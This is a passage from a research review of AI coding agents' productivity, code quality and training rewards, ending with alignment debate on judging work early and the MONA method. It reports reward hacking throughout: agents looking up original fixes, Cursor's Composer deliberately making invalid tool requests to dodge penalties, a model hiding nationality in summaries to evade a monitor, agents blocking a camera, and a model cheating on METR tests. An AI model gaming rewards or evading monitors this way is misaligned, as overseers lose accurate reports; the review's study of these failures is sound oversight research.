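The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human work, such as reviewing a PR or preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for that human work. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong the limit is. If X is the amount of code and H the amount of human work, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

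output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With H fixed at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

The model fits the numbers, but it assumes that human bottlenecks cause the shrinkage. The shrinkage could also occur because teams put more into each release, or throw away much of the extra code because it isn't good enough. Demirer and colleagues can't measure code quality directly, so they can't tell these explanations apart. They do have data on apps from four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps never find even a modest audience. The researchers say the extra apps may be worse, or users may be slow to discover them.

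### Timing developers with and without AI

Developers who get a new tool start choosing different tasks, which complicates field studies of its effects. METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), addressed this by randomly deciding, for each task, whether developers could use AI. The 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial prompted METR's first comparison of test results with human review.

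Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers thought afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Completion time includes reading, checking and correcting the AI's output, so on these projects working with the tool took more time than it saved. The 19% figure doesn't separate time spent on repair from time spent writing prompts or waiting, and it excludes any repair done after the developer considered the task finished.

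In August 2025, METR started a new experiment with newer tools and more developers. For the developers who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For new recruits, it estimates that AI shortened tasks by 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR describes the data as an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), because developers kept some work out of the experiment. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), they did so because they expected AI to speed that work up. Many also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task less meaningful. METR thinks AI from late 2025 probably sped up these developers, but it can't determine by how much.

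Random assignment is therefore getting harder to use as the tools improve. The experiments measured speed, so they don't show whether the faster work was also good.

### Delivery failures and duplicated code

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software professionals every year. It reports throughput, which is how much a team ships and how quickly, and stability, which reflects how often a release fails and needs repair. According to the andygauge site's summary, DORA's 2024 report associated each 25% increase in AI adoption with a 1.5% decrease in throughput and a 7.2% decrease in stability.

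The next report, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), drew on nearly 5,000 responses. AI adoption was now linked to higher throughput, but it was still linked to lower stability (Google Cloud, 2025). Google Cloud says that more changes cause instability when a team lacks strong automated tests and fast feedback. This explanation is incomplete, because more changes of the same kind would produce more failures without raising the percentage of releases that fail. For that percentage to rise, the changes have to get larger or worse, or the checks on them weaker, and the survey can't show which.

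The reports compare people who use AI more with otherwise similar people who use it less, so they can't establish that AI caused the difference. According to the passage RedMonk quotes, respondents who used AI more also reported better code quality. That is hard to reconcile with less stable releases unless something other than code quality is causing the instability or the respondents are misjudging. METR's developers misjudged their own speed by about 39 percentage points, and METR (2026) names inaccurate answers to complex quantitative questions as the most severe problem with surveys. Google also sells AI coding tools and cloud services, and DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) lists paying sponsors. A seller of AI tools would be unlikely to invent a link between AI use and less stable releases, but the advice to invest in better platforms suits a cloud company.

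GitClear has the opposite commercial interest, because it sells software that measures code quality and developer output. Its 2026 analysis with GitKraken, which sells tools for working with Git, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports the main results:

- Duplicated blocks of five or more lines are up 81% on the pre-AI baseline.
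- Moved code, a sign that developers are reorganising existing code for reuse, is down 70%.
- Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year are down 74% since 2023.
- Code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause is up 47%.

Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive and the report's author, told LeadDev that duplication had grown less in the latest data than before.

These trends have no comparison group, so they mix the effect of AI with anything else that changed in software after 2023. The report found AI assistance in only a quarter of commits. If the other three-quarters had stayed at the old level of duplication and commits were of similar size, the AI-assisted ones would need about 4.2 times the old level to raise the total by 81%. That is possible, but undisclosed AI use or larger AI-assisted commits would make the increase easier to explain. GitClear's *AI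 Research Background* also lists a January 2026 report called "Coding Tools Attract Top Performers – But Do They Create Them?" That question applies to comparisons between heavy users and everyone else, because stronger developers may be more likely to use the tools heavily.

Software Improvement Group, which sells software assessments, says in *State of Software 2026* (2026) that AI-generated code is less maintainable than human code. Vendors publish many claims of this kind.

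### Why the results conflict

The results differ most clearly on speed. In the open-source projects, the gain had disappeared after two months, while at the company it kept growing for nine months. The company's developers had a public target and unlimited budgets, whereas a volunteer who lost interest in Cursor could stop using it, and the study would still count the project as an adopter. The tools also differed. The last of the open-source projects adopted Cursor in March 2025, and the company's steepest growth came after Opus 4.5 appeared in November.

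The age of the code may explain some of the slowdown METR measured. At the company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The developers in METR's study worked on mature projects they knew well, where an early-2025 tool had less to add.

The same codebase could show both the rise in complexity found after adopting Cursor and the steady reverts found at the company. Developers mostly revert changes that go wrong quickly and visibly, while complexity matters only when somebody has to modify the code. The studies can't confirm this, because He, Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure complexity and He, Miller and colleagues didn't measure reverts. The steady reverts are harder to reconcile with DORA's results, because an unstable release should lead to a revert. But teams often repair a bad release with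 a further change instead of undoing it, and the company's extra bug fixes could include such repairs.

GitClear reports an 81% rise in duplication, while the rise after adopting Cursor was 7% and could be zero. This is partly because their definitions of duplication differ. SonarQube, which produced the Cursor figure, usually requires at least ten repeated statements, while GitClear counts five lines. GitClear's data also run a year longer, into a period when agents were writing far more of the code. Some of the projects that never adopted Cursor were probably using other AI tools. If those tools also increased duplication, comparing the two groups would miss part of the increase that GitClear's trend includes.

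## Training and scoring agents on more than tests

Training agents on more than tests could help if training on tests is why their code passes tests but disappoints maintainers. There are other possible causes, though.

### Does training on tests cause the gap?

Agents may write clumsy code because the reward gives a tidy patch and a clumsy one the same score. The model may not be able to write better code yet, or it may be able to but wasn't asked to. METR suspected this last explanation for many of the faults its reviewers found.

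Asking for quality does help in some settings. In SlopCodeBench, a prompt that listed bad habits cut erosion nearly in half, so the models could write less tangled code than they did by default. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found that, on mostly short programming tasks, adding a quality instruction to a single request increased maintainability warnings for all four models tested. The readability benchmarks already specified the desired quality, so the extra instruction had less to add.

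Stronger models also write cleaner code without special prompting. Across 13 models, Kadam found a correlation of −0.96 between the share of new programming-contest problems a model solved and its maintainability warnings per thousand lines. This is consistent with weaker models lacking the skill to write clean code. But the developers of stronger models may also have changed the rewards used in training, as Cursor did. METR's maintainers also judged GPT-5's code substantially worse than Claude Opus 4's, although the two models passed about as many tests.

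Isolating the effect of the reward would require training one copy of a model on tests alone and another on tests plus a measure of quality, then having maintainers review passing patches from both. Including patches from the model before this training would show whether training on tests makes passing code worse or just fails to improve it.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, from July 2021 to October 2026. Researchers have documented that reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's answers and teach it to exploit tests, but Kadam found no study that measured either as an effect on code quality.

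There is better evidence that the reward affects how a model gets its passes. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained a model with and without a monitor that reads the agent's whole command log and lowers the reward for shortcuts, such as looking up the project's original fix. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Result | Tests only | Tests plus monitor |
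|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes (the sum) | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model scores nearly eight points lower on the tests alone, but 20 points higher when flagged passes are excluded. The same monitor was used in training and to label shortcuts afterwards, so any shortcut it missed counts as honest work. The experiment also measured shortcuts, not maintainability. It makes it more plausible that a test-only reward contributes to the gap between passing tests and lasting quality, but how much it contributes is unknown.

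Developers don't need to settle the cause before trying other signals, which differ mainly in when they arrive and which actions they can reward:

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-quality metric | Countable features, such as warnings or complexity | With the test results | Usually the whole episode |
| LLM judge | Whether the work meets written criteria | During the episode or just after it | One step, a stretch of steps or the whole patch |
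| Later task | Whether the next change succeeds | After at least one more episode | The whole earlier episode |
| User behaviour | Whether people accept, keep or complain about the work | Seconds to hours later | Usually the response the user reacted to |

### Code-quality metrics

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) uses the simplest design, a weighted sum of three scores between 0 and 1: readable formatting, the share of hidden tests passed, and an automated quality score, which has slightly more weight than the others. In a sum, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. With invented weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a program with perfect formatting and quality scores that passes no tests gets 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.7. A correct, perfectly formatted program with a quality score of 0.25 gets 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1, which is also 0.7.

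Rewarding quality alone is worse. Kadam describes a model that learned to submit empty code or comments, and another study in which effectively empty output got a perfect score on a standard maintainability index. Requiring the tests to pass prevents such empty submissions from being rewarded.

Kadam tried this on two of Google's open Gemma 4 models, rewarding programs that passed the tests and triggered no warnings from automated code checkers. Maintainability warnings fell by about 14 and 15 per thousand lines compared with a single attempt by the untrained models. Kadam also compared the trained models with a much simpler method, which draws four programs from the untrained model and keeps one that passes the visible tests with the fewest warnings. The trained models reliably beat this method only on warning counts. Training mostly gave no reliable advantage on complexity, LLM judges'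 scores or security tests, which the reward didn't include. On DeepSWE's longer tasks, the larger model solved 15.5% before training and 13.7% after, and the smaller one stayed at about 10%.

This is close to the missing experiment, but without a copy trained only on tests it can't show how test rewards affect quality. It does show that a model can get much better at a metric without getting much better at what the metric stands for. Choosing among a model's outputs can have a similar effect without any training. As Kadam drew more programs per task and kept the one with the fewest warnings, the warnings kept falling, but on one benchmark a smaller share of the chosen programs was correct for both Gemma models.

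Metrics are also easy to game. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its own coding model and gives the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. The erosion formula in SlopCodeBench has the same weakness. Even without gaming, it is unclear what a developer would gain from a better score, since Patel and colleagues found that standard complexity measures of the inherited code didn't predict which version would make the next change fail.

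### Judges with written criteria

An LLM judge can consider things that are hard to count, such as whether a patch reuses a function the project already has. It can also grade an agent's individual steps, which a test run at the end can't do.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a judge to build training data for a 36-billion-parameter model. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and the judge scores them on four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, planning from what the agent already knows, and avoiding errors. The agent carries out the highest-scoring one. In a second version, the agent runs several alternative sequences of steps and the judge compares them in pairs. This is easier for a weak judge because longer sequences differ more. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 500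 of the resulting attempts.

They report higher accuracy on SWE-bench Verified and fewer bad habits than when they selected attempts by test results alone. Since the base model was the same, the improvement came from the selection method. But none of the four criteria covers how easy the finished code will be to change. An attempt that fails the tests still never enters the training data, however good its steps were. The judge is also given the golden patch, so it may favour steps that lead towards the human's solution over equally good alternatives.

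Other judges can consider maintainability to a limited extent. A judging prompt in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) counts certain details as evidence only if they show a concrete behavioural, compatibility or maintainability risk that affects the task's outcome, so technical debt that causes problems only in later changes would not count.

Models can also learn to write whatever a judge scores highly. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the models' code grew longer and longer. The team replaced that judge with one that receives recordings of a program clicking through the page in a browser. Code length then stayed stable, and test scores were higher than with the earlier judges.

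To judge whole projects, the Qwen Team let an agent write and run its own checks. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failing tests. With better instructions, the judge picked the best of up to four projects in 67% of cases, up from 58%, but still more detailed instructions lowered this to 60%. "Best" meant the highest score on the project's original tests, so the figures don't measure whether the judge notices problems those tests miss.

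The evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges agree with people about code quality. In one benchmark that Kadam reviews, LLM readability scores correlated weakly with human ratings for Java (0.25) and almost not at all for Python (0.02). In other studies, renaming variables or adding comments changed the judges' scores. Kadam's own judge, which adjusts for length, did much better. Its agreement with Kadam's ratings of 440 programs was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 between Kadam and a colleague. A judge can therefore agree with one person about as well as two people agree with each other, though these raters worked at the same company.

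### Senior SWE-bench and the tasteful solve

Senior SWE-bench is a benchmark of 100 tasks that uses LLM judges to score finished work. It reports how often agents achieve a basic solve and how often they achieve a tasteful one. A basic solve requires a patch that passes tests of the program's behavior. A tasteful solve also requires the patch to do well on quality measures, including whether it is bloated and whether it follows the codebase's practices.

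Snorkel AI's *Coding benchmarks for real-world software engineering* gave these tasteful solve rates on 3 November 2026: 39.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 36.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 34.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. It doesn't list their basic rates. The best available comparison is from July, in Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*:

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share of basic solves that were tasteful |
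|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 44% | 30.5% | about 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |

(Ehrenberg says Opus 5's basic rate is a 40% improvement on Opus 4.8's, and the 44% follows from that.)

The basic rate rose by about 18 points from one model to the next, but the tasteful rate rose by only 4. METR saw something similar between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. The first comparison covers a single pair of models, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had the same tasteful rate as Opus 5 with lower basic rates.

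Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, grade each patch, and the benchmark averages their scores on each criterion. Ehrenberg reports that the panel is about 4% harsher than a single judge and more consistent when it grades the same patch twice. Snorkel AI compared the judges with expert human annotators and was satisfied, but the post gives no agreement figures. Using judges from two companies reduces the risk that one favours its own maker's models, but the panel could still favour both companies' models over everyone else's.

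The leaderboard excludes any task on which a top model successfully cheated, for example by copying the fix from a newer release of the package. That removed five tasks and left 95, so Opus 5.5 leads Astra by between two and three tasks. In July, three models tied with 33 tasteful solves each, but only 13 tasks were solved tastefully by all three.

How much a quality standard lowers coding agents' scores depends heavily on the standard, so a single "quality gap" figure means little without its criteria. Kadam found that the quality criteria in FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of mergeable code, lowered leading models' scores by only 1 to 8 points. On SusVibes, a security benchmark, the same models' pass rates were 38 to 44 points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests. For Opus 5 on Senior SWE-bench, the difference is 27 points.

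### Reviewers that evolve with the coder

A fixed judge may become easier to fool as the coder improves. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the judge change too. Their system leaves the language model unchanged and repeatedly edits the software around it, including the parts that direct the model to write code and to review code. It keeps an archive of the versions and develops the promising ones further.

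For a set period, one reviewer grades all the coders' patches. Meanwhile, the system tests rival reviewers on a balanced set of public patches that had been accepted or rejected. If a rival does better, it takes over, and the system deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer. The patches that the old reviewer approved go into a pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them, though some may have been good. When the researchers applied the same pressure to reviewers of scientific papers, the reviewers became less accurate overall but stopped favouring AI-written papers.

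In tests on DeepSWE with GPT-6 Astra at low effort, the best coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search without an evolving reviewer and 68.8% for Astra with standard software. These percentages fit a held-out set of 28 tasks or a multiple of 28, so the seven-point lead over the similar search could be a difference of as few as two tasks.

Only the top reviewer rejected most of the patches that failed the tests, and the others were too lenient. A reviewer that approves nearly everything gives the coder almost no information, and its mistakes would be hard to notice without patches whose outcomes are already known. DeepSWE's tests provide those outcomes, but nothing similar exists for maintainability. The coders' final scores also came from tests, so the experiment shows that a good reviewer can help an agent pass tests, but not that the code was easier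 to maintain.

### Rewards from the next task

Basing an agent's reward on later tasks would measure maintainability most directly. The agent makes one change, another agent attempts the next change on top of it, and the first agent's reward depends on whether the second succeeds. The paired experiments on agent-written code already have most of the setup this needs. But Pan and colleagues point out that recent benchmarks with sequences of tasks still score each task by its own tests, and Kadam's list of the signals researchers have used doesn't include success on a later task.

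One reason may be the compute required. Suppose the next change succeeds 50% of the time on the developers' code and 45% on the agent's, a gap close to the average loss in the two paired experiments. With n attempts on each version, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n). Eight attempts on each give an error of 25 points, too large to detect a five-point effect. Reducing the error to 2.5 points takes about 800 attempts on each version, for a single patch. Training can average out noise over thousands of episodes, and some patches lower the success rate by far more than five points, but the signal would still take a lot of compute.

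A reward from the next task might also add less than it seems to, since most of the loss that Pan and colleagues measured came from code that had already failed earlier tests. The reward would mostly reflect problems that better tests could have caught sooner. It would be most useful in cases like parse_crontab, where a narrow fix passed two rounds of tests before it broke a later change.

The reward would apply to the whole first episode, without identifying which decisions helped or hurt. Agents could also game it. If the next tasks are predictable, an agent could write speculative code to prepare for them. If the same model makes both changes, it might settle on conventions that suit itself but confuse people.

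Iacob and colleagues use a related idea to improve the agent's own software. To choose which version to develop further, their search uses the pooled success rate of each version and its descendants, because a version's own success rate is a poor predictor of its descendants' success. This is the only published case here that uses later results to evaluate an earlier change, and the changes are to an agent, not to a customer's codebase.

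### What users do with the code

Users' behaviour can be a very quick signal. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the documentation of the reinforcement-learning project RLinf, describes an editor plugin that suggests code as the user types. The plugin records an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Credit is easy to assign because each signal belongs to one suggestion, but ten seconds is barely enough time to read the code.

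The user's next message is more informative on longer tasks. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies. "No, revert it" counts as negative, and accepting the result and moving on to a new request can count as positive. After the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

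The label applies to the stretch of work just before the reply, so a conversation can contain both good and bad stretches. For each stretch S, the training method compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π₀:

r(S) = sum over the tokens in S of [log π(token) − log π₀(token)]

A positive r means the model has become more likely to write that stretch. Training raises r for approved stretches and lowers it for rejected ones, relative to a running average. The pressure weakens once r is far enough from that average in the intended direction. The model learns to imitate neutral stretches.

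This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, from 54.2% when the model imitated everything, and the score on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Discarding the rejected stretches did worse than imitating everything, probably because even a bad stretch contains useful steps. But all these scores are based on tests. Most of the complaints were about execution errors (56.6%) or misunderstood requests (21.1%), so users' replies mainly teach the model to get the task right, which tests already reward.

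Cursor trains on a slightly later signal, users' responses to its Composer model. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it on benchmarks before releasing the next version. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic with Composer 1.5, agents' edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

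These are small improvements in behaviour that users care about. But Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit has to last to count as persisting, and they write that Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An edit can also persist because nobody has looked at it, as can lines of code in public repositories.

Composer found ways around the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool request, so Composer learned to make one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky ones. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed the editing rate falling.

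Cursor expects that as agents work unattended for hours, users will give feedback less often, but the feedback will be clearer because they will be judging a complete result. It is adapting its training to this slower feedback. A user who returns after a few hours can judge whether the feature works, but usually nobody has had to change the code by then.

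## Can work be judged before its consequences appear?

Most of the signals that developers can train agents on are available before anyone knows how the work will turn out. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, have argued for years about how much to trust such early judgements. They expect to supervise systems whose work they couldn't have produced themselves, so they need to know whether they can at least check it.

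### Checking work and producing it

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) argues that, as a general principle, evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike, then at OpenAI, hoped to have AI systems do much of the research on alignment while people checked the results. If checking takes far less effort than doing the work, people's verdicts can serve as a training reward even for tasks that are too hard for them to do themselves.

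Some of his examples are formal, such as proofs, which are much harder to find than to check. Others are everyday, such as football fans who can see who is winning without being able to play, and buyers who can compare phones they couldn't build. He also cites peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it. Two separate committees still agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it.

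That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Leike also limits the claim to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

Critics reply that the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased sample. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it's no surprise that checking is the easy part there. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

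Defenders answer that a customer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Critics reply that this works only if the customer notices the problem, and that a producer under pressure to get work accepted will tend towards faults the customer overlooks. Reinforcement learning creates that pressure without any intent to deceive. Defenders then suggest using a second AI to look for faults, because confirming a reported security hole is much easier than finding it. This makes each reported fault easier to check, but it doesn't establish that there are no others.

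Leike concedes some of this. He expects deliberately deceptive work to be harder to evaluate, and he calls it an open question whether evaluating code is easier than writing it if the evaluator isn't allowed to run it.

### Why delay makes checking harder

In most of these examples, the facts needed to judge the work already exist, even if finding them takes a lot of effort. When the consequences come later, some of those facts don't exist yet, so the evaluator has to predict them.

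Leike discusses a hypothetical AI system that designs a drug by predicting how the body will respond, but can't explain its reasoning. A clinical trial could test the drug, but might not reveal side effects that take many years to appear. He accepts that his preferred method, in which AI assistants help people evaluate, wouldn't work well there unless people had enough of a safety margin to train on real outcomes.

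A duplicated function is a milder version of the same problem. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that somebody will need to change the function within a year, and that half the people who change it will miss the copy. The duplicate then has a one-in-ten chance of causing a bug that year. A reviewer who knows these odds still can't tell which such patches will cause bugs, and a single outcome is almost no evidence of whether the reviewer judged well.

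The delay before consequences appear is a problem for the agent too, since it can't foresee the next change any better than the reviewer can. But the agent can often reduce the risk by reusing existing functions and following the project's conventions. A reviewer who insists on such patches avoids many hard forecasts but also rejects some unusual patches that would have been fine.

### Three questions about coding agents

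The results on coding agents bear on three separate questions:

- Does the cheap signal predict later outcomes? Partly, because in SWE-Maintain, agent-written code that had failed earlier tests made the next task clearly harder, while code that had passed them made little difference.
- Could a better evaluator have predicted those outcomes at the same moment? Often yes for plain errors, which fuller tests can expose, but the standard complexity measures in CodeThread and SWE-Maintain didn't predict which working code would make the next change fail.
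- Does an agent trained on the early signal also get better at the later outcome? Nobody knows, because nobody seems to have published the training experiment that would isolate the effect of the reward.

### How typical is software?

Software is easier to judge early than most kinds of work. Tests are quick and exact, a team can usually undo a bad change, and the bugs and reverts that follow a merge often appear within weeks. Researchers can also try the same next task on two versions of the code, which nobody can do with a company's strategy. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses software as an example of work that is easier to check than to do. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking whether it works properly takes little time. That check wouldn't show how hard the code will be to change.

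Software is an uncertain guide to other fields. Developers have trained coding agents against tests on a large scale, which may make tests more misleading than a measure nobody optimises for. In many other fields, the early measure is a person's overall opinion, for example of a legal memo. That opinion covers more than a test does, but polished writing can sway it.

People also modify software for years, whereas a translation or a one-off chart has few later consequences that a careful reader couldn't foresee on the first day. At the other extreme are decisions that nobody can reverse, such as giving patients a drug with slow side effects. Software has slow consequences too, but the experiments so far have been too short to measure them.

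### Weak reviewers and checkable evidence

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that nobody really knew how well the proposed methods of helping people evaluate AI work would perform, and that he wanted to build prototypes and see. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on coding agents, asking when a weaker model can reliably decide whether a stronger agent's patch solves its issue.

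Their main set contains 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 at SWE-bench tasks. Of these, 101 failed the official tests, and in 76 of those failures the agent had left out something the task required. One issue asked Django, a web framework, to reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of query. The agent added a check that the value was in the list (True, False) and wrote its own test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check let 1 through. Such omissions are hard to spot because the patch edits the right place and looks complete. In a preliminary set, a small model (Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters) given only the patches accepted all nine omissions.

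The reviewers did much better when told what to look for. Researchers removed a piece of logic from each of 15 patches. When the notes given to the reviewers named the missing piece, Llama's detection rate rose from 7% to 100% and GPT-4.1's rose from 53% to 100%. This supports the defenders' point that a reported fault is easy to confirm. But the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it. For real patches, an automatic process wrote the notes without knowing what was missing, and nobody checked them.

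The table shows how six reviewers did on 122 patches, 90 bad and 32 good, that the researchers had set aside for the final test. With the unchecked notes, no reviewer's rejection rate was more than 10 percentage points higher for bad patches than for good ones. The last two columns show how the same reviewers did with the official test results.

| Reviewer (parameters, where known) | Bad patches rejected, unchecked notes | Good patches rejected, unchecked notes | Bad patches rejected, official results | Good patches rejected, official results |
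|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32 billion) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72 billion) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

The official tests also decided which patches counted as good, so the perfect scores came from reviewers who had been given the answer. Guo and colleagues present these columns as an upper limit on what a reviewer could do with a decisive check. Surprisingly, some reviewers with the official results still got it wrong. In the wrong rejections the researchers examined on another set of patches, the reviewer wrote that the tests had failed when the evidence showed they had passed. They recommend acting on a clear test result automatically instead of having a small model interpret it.

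Nobody has the official tests when a new patch arrives, so the researchers also built a version that could work without them:

1. Reject the attempt if it changed no code.
2. Reject it if an automatic code check finds an error that the patch caused.
3. Have a model write a test for the issue, and keep the test only if it fails on the old code. Accept the patch if it passes the test and reject it if it fails.
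4. If no usable test results, let Llama decide by five votes, with the option of answering "uncertain".

On 121 of the set-aside patches, this system rejected 76% of the bad ones and 66% of the good ones. Of its 89 rejections, 68 (76%) were correct. But 74% of the 121 patches were bad, so a developer would learn almost nothing new from a rejection. On 59 patches by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system rejected 80% of the bad ones and 67% of the good ones.

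The last step, Llama, received 85 of the 121 patches and caused 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. The generated tests were more useful, but only for identifying bad patches. Of the patches that failed a generated test, 82% were bad, while only 30% of those that passed were good. Passing one test is weak evidence that a patch is good because the test covers one behaviour, and the patch may have omitted something elsewhere.

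Guo and colleagues call a requirement groundable if the reviewer has an independent check that can settle whether the patch meets it. Their study suggests that such checks matter more than the size of the reviewing model. However, they tested older or smaller models, and a current leading model might do better. The study also covers only whether the patch passes today's tests. For maintainability, the decisive check would be the next change to the code, which hasn't been made yet.

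### MONA: rewarding a step for its expected value

Better evidence makes early judgements more accurate. An alternative is to accept imperfect judgements and limit how far training can exploit their faults. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a 2025 paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, mostly Google DeepMind researchers, takes this approach.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a later step also reinforces the earlier steps that made it possible. This is how agents learn to plan, and it is also how they can learn to prepare a cheat in one step and collect on it in another. MONA cuts that link. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the immediate rewards for an agent's steps, then, leaving out any discount for delay, step 1 is trained on

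- ordinary method: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + ... to the end of the episode
- MONA: r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, and can take as long as necessary, but must not look at what the step actually led to.

In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored each test for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers. Thorough tests earn 0.9 and the agent's code passes 60% of them, for a total of 1.5. If all ten tests use numbers that aren't prime, they also earn 0.9 because each is correct, but a function that always answers "no" passes every one, for a total of 1.9. The ordinary method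 credits the test-writing step with the total, so it favours the weak tests. MONA credits that step with 0.9 in both cases, so it favours neither set.

In the real experiment, the ordinary method did produce simple tests and trivial code. Its agents earned more reward during training than MONA's but did worse on thorough tests the researchers had held back. MONA's agents kept writing varied tests. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

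A second experiment is more relevant to judging work by its results. A model summarised loan applications, then decided on each one from its own summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. Under the ordinary method, the model learned to signal nationality through how positive the summary sounded, and its decisions were nearly perfect. The model trained with MONA was right about 70% of the time, the most possible without using nationality. But when the researchers based the approval on how a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the model again signalled nationality in its summaries.

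Training agents on whether the next task succeeds may carry a similar risk, because the first agent can influence that outcome too. The risk is smaller if people write the next task's tests, since the agent can't weaken those.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers, and it doesn't improve the overseer. An agent that copies a function usually isn't following a multi-step plan, so MONA won't discourage the copying if the overseer doesn't object to it.

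The paper advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, partly because people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking. METR later had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated, which seems to weaken that advice, although METR did detect much of the cheating.

There has been little follow-up to the MONA paper. The blog post *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, describes the method for a wider audience, and according to a reply in the comments, the core team has moved on to other work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a pilot study by an independent researcher, returns to the paper's third experiment, a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. In the original data, agents trained the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA's agents never cheated and did the task as intended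 99.9% of the time.

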